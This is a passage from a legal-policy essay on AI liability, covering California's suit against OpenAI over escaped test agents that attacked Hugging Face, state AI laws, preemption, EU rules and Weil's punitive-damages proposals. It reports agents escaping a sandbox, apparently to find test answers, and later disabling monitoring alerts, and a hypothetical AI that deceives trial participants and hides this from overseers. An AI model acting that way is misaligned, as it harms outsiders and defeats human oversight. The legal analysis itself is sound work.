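In *People v. OpenAI*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta is using a lawsuit over a past attack to try to stop future ones. He filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and says they accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and says it learned that it had lost control of the agents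 only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company misled people by promising secure testing and constant oversight.

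According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The complaint does not show that the others were comparable to the attack on Hugging Face, and "lost control" could describe anything from violating a minor rule to breaking into a hospital's records. The alleged gap is still serious because it comes from the company's own statements to investigators.

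The state says it could not find out more because OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to both the state and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI provided public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later. Companies often take longer than that to search and review their files, so an outsider cannot yet tell whether OpenAI was obstructing the investigation or just slow.

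OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The point about other labs is more useful as an argument for wider regulation than as a defense, since a driver cannot avoid a speeding fine by showing that others were speeding. But it could help OpenAI if the court asks what a reasonable AI company would have done. By early December, no judge had ruled on the allegations.

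### Why the state needs no injured client

Bonta is suing on behalf of the people of California and does not claim that the attack injured anyone he represents. The federal standing rules do not bind state courts, because the Constitution's limit to "cases" and "controversies" applies only to federal courts. Each state decides who can sue in its courts, and California's legislature has authorized the attorney general to bring both claims in this suit.

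Public nuisance is useful against a continuing danger because the usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the condition or pay for removing it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), California counties and cities sued companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier, and an appeals court required three of the companies to pay to remove it from older homes. Because the money was for preventing future poisonings, the plaintiffs did not have to connect a company's paint to a particular sick child. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

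Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, including those that run critical infrastructure. Courts have sometimes rejected such broad uses of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI can cite that reasoning, but it fits this case less well because the state objects to experiments that reached outsiders' computers, not to the sale of ChatGPT.

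California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can try to prove fraud by showing that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to deceive the public, as New Mexico did against Meta under its own law. The state can also use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes, because a business practice that violates another statute usually counts as "unlawful" under this one.

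The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. A court order on how the company tests its models could matter more than any of these sums, because it would apply to future experiments.

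To get that order, Bonta will probably have to show that the danger continues. A company can argue that it has already fixed the problem, much as a polluter can avoid a Clean Water Act penalty by stopping within 60 days of a notice. The state can respond that in early October, well after OpenAI had begun tightening its safeguards, the company reported that agents working inside it were able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

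### What a private group could copy

Four nonprofits brought a similar case in the same San Francisco court four days before Bonta's filing. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Their lawyers include Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and adds other incidents, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. Hetzscholdt (2026) writes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the nonprofits want to halt advanced AI development, and finds their evidence of escaped agents credible but their claims about existential threats speculative.

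These plaintiffs avoid some of Hunt's problems because they chose a state court, named five companies instead of one, and can describe events that have already occurred. If a company moved such a case to federal court and the plaintiffs lacked federal standing, the judge would generally have to return it to state court instead of dismissing it.

But a private plaintiff has fewer powers than the attorney general.

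| | Attorney general | Private group |
|---|---|---|
| Loss needed under the Unfair Competition Law | None | Lost money or property |
| Loss needed for public nuisance | None | An injury different in kind from the public's |
| Civil penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Court order to change a practice | Yes | Yes |
| Company's files before suing | By subpoena | No right to them |
| Legal costs | The state pays | The group pays, but may recover fees if it wins |

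The largest obstacle to suing under California's Unfair Competition Law is that private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The law once let anyone sue for the public's benefit. In 1998 the state's supreme court allowed a company called Stop Youth Addiction to sue a grocery chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the company itself had lost nothing. Voters added the requirement in 2004 through Proposition 64, after businesses complained about lawyers who used the law to extract settlements.

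A group may still qualify to sue based on its own spending. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the 200 to 250 hours a doctors' association's staff spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as lost money or property, as long as the time was not spent preparing to sue. An AI safety group that paid staff to help hospitals protect themselves from escaped AI agents might meet this test, but a group that only published reports on the danger would have a harder case. Both would find it harder to rely on their spending in federal court, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's conduct.

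Even if they have standing, the nonprofits are asking a judge for much more than Bonta is. An order to isolate test environments or report escapes resembles what courts already require of polluters, and an expert could check whether the company obeyed. An order to halt advanced AI development would require one judge to decide which models are too advanced and when work can resume. The nonprofits could accept narrower terms, and a safety group without their resources could take its evidence to a state official. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that 15 states demanded answers from the company about the July attack, and each may have a consumer protection law it can enforce without waiting for an injured client.

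## Laws that open or close the courts to AI claims

An industry that loses in court can ask for protection from a legislature, where lobbying counts for more. Judges developed most of tort law, but legislatures can override it, and one statute can end thousands of suits that companies would otherwise have to win or settle one at a time.

### What four industries gave in return

Congress has limited suits against several industries, on very different terms.

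| Law | Protection for the industry | What it gave in return |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette labeling acts (1965 and 1969) | States cannot impose their own health rules on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes | Warnings on packs and, from 1971, no advertising on television or radio |
| Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power (1957) | A cap on total liability for an accident, at first $560 million | Compulsory insurance and a fund for victims, now about $16 billion |
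| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | Families must apply to a public fund before they can sue | A tax on each dose, which pays for the fund |
| Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) | No suits over crimes committed with guns, with a few exceptions | A lock or similar device with each handgun that dealers sell |

The nuclear and vaccine laws gave victims something in place of the claims they lost. In 1957 private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors if a larger accident could bankrupt them. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and ruled out claims beyond the total. Reactor owners later replaced the public money by agreeing to contribute if any of them has a serious accident. In the worst accidents, they cannot escape liability by showing that they were careful. A family that applies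 to the vaccine fund doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If the family turns down the fund's offer and sues, it cannot claim that the vaccine's design was defective.

Gun makers gave up much less. In the late 1990s, cities had sued them over shootings, much as states had sued the tobacco industry. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, describes both sets of suits as a response to years of legislative inaction. The 2005 act ended most of the gun suits, including some already in court, and created no fund for victims. One exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on how guns are sold or marketed. Families of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on it in a suit that Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

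The cigarette acts barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on advertising but did not mention lawsuits, and most lawyers took the phrase to mean state statutes and regulations. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a damages award can also be a "requirement", because it is meant to change what companies do. Smokers could no longer claim that cigarette advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, though they could still sue for fraud. *Tort Reform and Implied Conflict Preemption* (Kotler, 2011) quotes another scholar's view that preemption has since become "one of the most powerful defenses in all of products liability law".

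Companies can also gain this protection when Congress appears to have refused it. Alexis Geier was injured in a Honda without an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers introduce airbags gradually, and the car-safety act of 1966 preserved common-law liability even for cars that met federal standards. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court nevertheless barred the suit by five votes to four, because a verdict requiring airbags would have frustrated the gradual approach. Kotler complains that the Court never explained how to identify the federal policy that a verdict would frustrate, and that lower-court judges have therefore relied on their own politics.

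### Who can enforce the new AI laws

Legislatures can also open the courts by creating duties and giving people the right to sue over them. The main American AI laws and one federal proposal differ sharply in who can sue.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
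| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Attorney general | Same as New York |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Not passed | Injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general | Damages |

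The first three laws deal with catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. It also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2028, which the other two states do not.

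A volunteer could check compliance with many of these duties as easily as check a factory's pollution reports, but could not collect a penalty for a breach. Under California's law, penalties require an action "brought only by the Attorney General", according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). The clause refers only to penalties, so a group that lost money because of a violation might still seek a court order under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, but only for a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

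The penalties are also small. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A large developer, by definition, has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. If an operator left out the reminders for 50,000 children, and each child could prove an injury, the minimum damages would be $50 million. A family could sue without waiting for an official to act, and being able to recover legal fees would make it easier to find a lawyer for a smaller case.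 But an advocacy group with no injured member could not sue under the law, so it helps such groups less than a citizen-suit provision would.

One likely reason for the difference is that legislators could meet people whom chatbots had allegedly harmed, but there were no survivors of an AI catastrophe to testify. Megan Garcia campaigned for SB 243. California has continued to legislate on harm to children. In September 2026 it required AI companies to adopt safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

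The AI LEAD Act would do more for injured people than any of the state laws. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, settling a question that OpenAI is now contesting in San Francisco. It would also let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Congress has not passed the bill. If it doesn't do so before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

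### Federal efforts to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have tried several ways to block them. One was a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the federal efforts that followed. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal law already preempts some state AI rules.

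None of these steps has repealed a state law. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to do so. EPIC is right about the president, because an executive order cannot by itself preempt a state statute. The FTC has a stronger claim, because courts sometimes let a valid federal regulation displace state law, but a policy statement carries less legal weight than a regulation. Six months after the order, some states were regulating AI more (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge ahead*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July and said Congress had not acted because many of its members were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

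A federal statute would be a more serious threat to the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable laws or protections for minors, Broadband Breakfast reports. In November Trahan proposed changing it to let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of that version.

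The exception for general laws should protect ordinary negligence and product liability suits, such as the Raines' case against OpenAI. But it may not, because the car-safety act in *Geier* had a similar exception and the Court found preemption anyway. If the bill passed without a floor and a jury later found a developer negligent for not having an outsider audit its model, the developer could argue, as the cigarette makers did, that the verdict imposes a state-law audit requirement.

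Safety advocates disagree about whether to accept preemption of state laws in return for federal safety rules. In late 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged them to consider such a deal. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* covers the debate. A national audit requirement might be worth more than weak laws in three states. But a deal that also ended injury suits would be hard to justify unless it gave victims another way to get compensation, as the nuclear and vaccine laws did.

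### The Illinois bill on mass harm

Illinois also considered protecting AI developers from liability for the worst harms. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by an advanced model. The harm must involve a weapon of mass destruction, or conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a human did it.

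If the developer had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on the model, it would be liable for such harm only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. If such a developer's negligence helped someone carry out a chemical attack, the victims could sue under ordinary law if 60 people were seriously injured, but not if 160 were.

SB 3444 weakens the incentive to take care where the possible harm is greatest. Suppose better screening would cost a developer $30 million a year and cut the annual chance of a $2 billion attack from 3 percent to 1 percent. The screening would prevent $40 million of expected harm a year, so a company that had to pay for the harm would buy it. Under the bill, it would save the company nothing in damages unless a court was likely to find that going without it was reckless.

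A company that follows good safety rules has a reasonable claim to some protection, and the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argued that complying with a regulator's standards should reduce liability. SB 3444, however, would have let each developer write its own protocol. A developer could also have qualified for protection by meeting another state's similar rules, possibly including California's, which already bind the largest companies. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the bill did not require insurance or create a fund for victims.

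OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's head of state policy called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). The Senate extended the bill's deadline several times, then on May 22 the bill went back to the committee that schedules legislation, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has no liability shield. OpenAI endorsed that law too, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so advocates can't infer a company's position on liability from its support for safety rules.

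### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue over software. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Liability is strict, but an injured person still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link.

The directive classifies software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A European family therefore won't have to win the argument over whether software is a product or a service, which has occupied American judges. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. The developer remains responsible for defects that appear after the sale if they come from its updates or its failure to supply needed security updates.

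Suppose a chatbot released in 2027 recommends a dangerous combination of drugs to a student in Lyon, who takes it and suffers brain damage. Once her lawyers present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. If the lawyers obtain the tests but the model is too complex for them to prove exactly what went wrong, they may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

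These rules address the two problems that kept smokers from winning for forty years, proving causation and getting the companies' files. But disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, which is narrower than American discovery, and courts must protect trade secrets. The directive also does not provide for punitive damages and leaves Europe's loser-pays rules in place. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so an advocate cannot use it to sue over a danger that has not yet caused such harm.

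A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims that depend on fault, such as one that a company carelessly used a hiring system that discriminated against women. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. Such claims now depend mainly on the law of each member state.

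### xAI's suit against California

Companies also use the courts to challenge laws they dislike. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta to block it. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

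xAI did not have to wait for an injury in the way that Tamlyn Hunt did. As Scalia noted in *Lujan*, there is usually little doubt that someone can challenge a rule that applies directly to them. A company can therefore sue as soon as a safety law is about to bind it, while the people the law protects may have to wait until they are hurt.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning. To get the law suspended, xAI needed to show that it was likely to win. It came closest on its free-speech claim, according to PPC Land. xAI appealed, and *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) quotes its brief, which called the ruling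 "flawed from top to bottom".

In July, 28 scholars and civil society groups joined Tyler Whitmer's nonprofit in supporting California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label. Courts let governments require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about their products if the burden is not excessive. The law requires a company to disclose what kinds of data it used and where the data came from, but not to release the data or its source code. The coalition also argues that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

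Filing a brief costs far less than suing, and the groups needed neither an injured client nor their own standing. The appeals court had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the published safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, because they too are statements a company must make publicly.

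A lawsuit can affect a law even if no court rules on the case. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced the act before either case was decided. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC complained the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the act once after businesses objected to it.

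### Whether courts should be making these rules

Some critics call lawsuits like these "regulation through litigation" and argue that rules for a whole industry should come from people whom voters can remove. A jury hears about one injured person and not about the many who benefit from a product. Lawyers and companies can also negotiate rules in private, as they did in the settlement that limits how long teenagers can use Instagram. And a legislature that declines to regulate something may be doing what most voters want.

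The Center for Progressive Reform replies that courts dealt with dangerous products long before agencies existed, and that courts are the only forum where officials must hear and answer an ordinary citizen's complaint. Legislatures can still change the rules that courts make. Attorneys general, who won most of the changes at Meta, are elected in most states. A legislature's failure to act is also poor evidence of what voters want when a bill never gets a vote, as happened to the Kids Online Safety Act in the House.

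The objection is weak against an ordinary injury suit, in which a court decides whether one company owes one family money, but much stronger when four nonprofits ask a single judge to halt advanced AI development, which no American legislature has voted to do. Advocates who want a change that large need approval from a legislature, or at least from an official who answers to voters.

The objection also applies to companies. When judges find that a federal rule implicitly bars injury suits, they remove people's rights without a vote. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Geier*, warned against letting "unelected federal judges" impose their own ideas of tort reform on the states. Even when legislators vote for an immunity, their successors may find it hard to end. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act's protection to last ten years, until the young nuclear industry could buy enough insurance,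 but has since extended it to 2065.

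## Proposals to make liability cover catastrophic AI risk

The Price-Anderson Act limits what the nuclear industry would owe for its worst accidents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance, wants nearly the opposite for AI. Weil would make developers pay in advance for the catastrophes they risk causing.

Damages deter a company only if someone survives to sue, the company can pay, and a court can trace the harm to it. No one could sue after human extinction, and claims from a $1 trillion disaster could bankrupt almost any AI developer long before the victims were paid in full.

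The cause may also be impossible to trace. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the victims of a cyberattack would then struggle to prove which model the attackers used. Weil's proposal does little about this problem because it is meant for harms that a court could trace to a company but that the company could never pay for.

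### Strict liability and near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared as a draft in January 2024, proposes combining strict liability, a new use of punitive damages, and compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities.

Tort law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbor who keeps a tiger and a builder who blasts with dynamite. Weil would apply the same rule to training and deploying AI systems that developers cannot predict or control.

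Weil's summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains why negligence liability would not be enough. The injured person would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks that may be impossible when nobody knows how to make the system safe. He also thinks the precautions courts recognize would not include deciding not to build it.

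Strict liability alone leaves the largest harms uncompensated. Weil therefore proposes raising the damages in near misses, smaller cases where a system's failure could easily have been far worse. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents was arguably a near miss.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. Weil supposes that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

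### How the formula works

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm the company should have expected to cause. In the drug trial, CP / CT is one hundredth, so each participant gets $20 million of the $2 billion.

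EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average EP for all the injuries. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by 10 percent, EP is 0.2. Suppose the system deceived 50 of the participants (EP of 1) and recruited the other 50 honestly but miscalculated their doses (EP of 0.2). EA is then 0.6, so each deceived participant receives about $33.3 million and each of the others about $6.7 million, which keeps the total at $2 billion.

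That last step divides the money but does not test whether the company should owe it. If all 100 injuries came from dosing errors almost unrelated to the catastrophic risk, EP and EA would be equally low and the company would still owe $2 billion. Weil has said that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would have to check that overlap separately.

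The award also depends on how likely a near miss was when the company deployed the system. If the trial had only a 50 percent chance of going wrong, the company should have expected $5 million of compensable harm, not $10 million. Each participant must then receive $40 million for the company to face $2 billion on average.

| Chance of the near miss | Expected compensable harm | Punitive damages per participant | Total if it happens |
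|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion |
| 50% | $5 million | $40 million | $4 billion |
| 10% | $1 million | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 1% | $100,000 | $2 billion | $200 billion |

This is the 1/p multiplier again, with the same weakness. Few developers could pay $200 billion, so the problem the formula was meant to solve returns when near misses are rare. Weil suggests that courts could instead use the compensable harm a system has actually done, which is easier to measure. In the drug trial, that would fix the total at $2 billion whatever the chance of a near miss. A company with a 10 percent chance of a near miss would then expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

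Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if companies expect few near misses. Companies might also find ways to prevent small failures without making a catastrophe less likely, for instance by training a system to behave well in the situations that most often lead to lawsuits. A company that eliminated compensable injuries would owe no punitive damages, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

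### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

The U.S. Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), State Farm had refused to settle claims against a driver for his $50,000 policy limit, and a jury then found him liable for more than three times that amount. He and his wife sued the insurer, and Utah's supreme court approved $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Utah's court then reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

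Weil's $20 million in punitive damages per participant is 200 times the $100,000 each would receive in compensation. At a ratio of nine to one, each participant would receive $900,000 in punitive damages and the company would owe $90 million in total, or 4.5 percent of the expected loss. The Court allows higher ratios when an especially bad act causes little economic harm, but $100,000 per person may be too much for that exception to apply.

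One precedent helps Weil by letting courts consider harm that never happened when setting punitive damages. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other side millions if it had worked.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits whose injuries punitive damages can punish. The widow of an Oregon smoker won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury cannot punish a company for injuring people who are not parties to the case, although it can consider the danger to them when deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was. The Court also said that the potential harm considered in its earlier rulings was potential harm to the plaintiff. Oregon's supreme court later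 upheld the full award on a state-law ground, and the U.S. Supreme Court let it stand, so a very high ratio of punitive damages to compensation can survive. The rule against punishing a company for injuries to nonparties is still in force.

This rule is probably a greater obstacle than the ratio, because nearly all of the $2 billion is expected harm to strangers. Even if the catastrophe were certain to kill a particular participant, and a court valued that person's life at $10 million, a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe would amount to $20,000 in expected harm to that person.

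Weil acknowledges that courts have resisted high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages, but argues that the proposal suits the economic purpose of punitive damages, which is deterrence. This is a good policy argument, but the Supreme Court has mostly treated punitive damages as punishment. A legislature might avoid this difficulty by adopting a yearly tax on expected harm, an option listed in Shavell's survey, because the tax does not depend on any one plaintiff's injury.

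### Proving a small chance of catastrophe

A jury would also have to estimate N. Weil proposes that experts test a model for specific ways it could cause a disaster. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and the chance that the model would do it if capable. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being able to help release an engineered virus and a 1 percent chance of doing so if able, and the release would cost $1 trillion. That adds $1 billion to N. The total is a minimum, since the experts may have missed some ways.

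Small differences in these probabilities greatly change the award. Weil mentions a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a jury valued each of about 8 billion lives at $10 million, the expected harm, N, would be $80 billion. If the company's expert put the chance at one in 100 million, N would fall to $800 million. There are no past human extinctions to show which estimate is closer. Federal judges must exclude expert testimony that lacks a reliable method, so a jury might never hear either estimate.

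Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury sets damages after a system has failed, when people know more about it than a regulator did beforehand. This advantage is limited because, under Weil's formula, N is what a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or deployed the system. The failure can help experts choose which routes to examine, but it cannot change the probabilities they assign.

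### Whether strict liability is the right rule

Ramakrishnan agrees that tort law should cover AI developers but thinks negligence is a better standard for them than strict liability. Courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous product, such as a gun, as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how people use the product. The latest *Restatement* also excludes activities in common use, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common.

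A broad strict-liability rule could also punish useful work. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a chatbot teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into other people's cryptocurrency accounts. Few people would want the developer to pay for the thefts. Weil could limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus, but some abilities are hard to classify because they have both good and bad uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

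In response, Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits of AI separately, with grants or prizes. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how a developer trains a model to answer a particular question. A company that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine would still have reason to make its model refuse to discuss them. This objection is strong against strict liability for everything a chatbot does, but weaker against a rule limited to catastrophic abilities.

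Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence cannot cover a decision to release a system that nobody knows how to make safe. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. A court could apply the same reasoning to the release of an AI model. To make such cases easier to prove, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide.

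Negligence can also deter a judgment-proof company better than strict liability does, as with the company that stored explosives. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's cost plus expected loss | Society's cost plus expected harm |
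|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic program because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced program if courts accept that as reasonable care, since $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. It still would not buy the comprehensive program, which is best for society. Negligence therefore helps in this example, but less than Ramakrishnan suggests. Weil's punitive damages could make the comprehensive program worth buying, but only if near misses were common enough that the company could pay the damages.

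Either kind of liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because their own test results may become evidence against them. Weil's formula could make this worse, since an alarming test would raise N. The formula also counts risks the company should have known about, which makes avoiding tests less beneficial, but a jury would have to work out what the missing tests would have shown.

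Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose the harm they cause, or that do not use independent auditors. But he doubts any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought independent inspection before any harm occurs was urgently needed.

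### Dean Ball's private regulators

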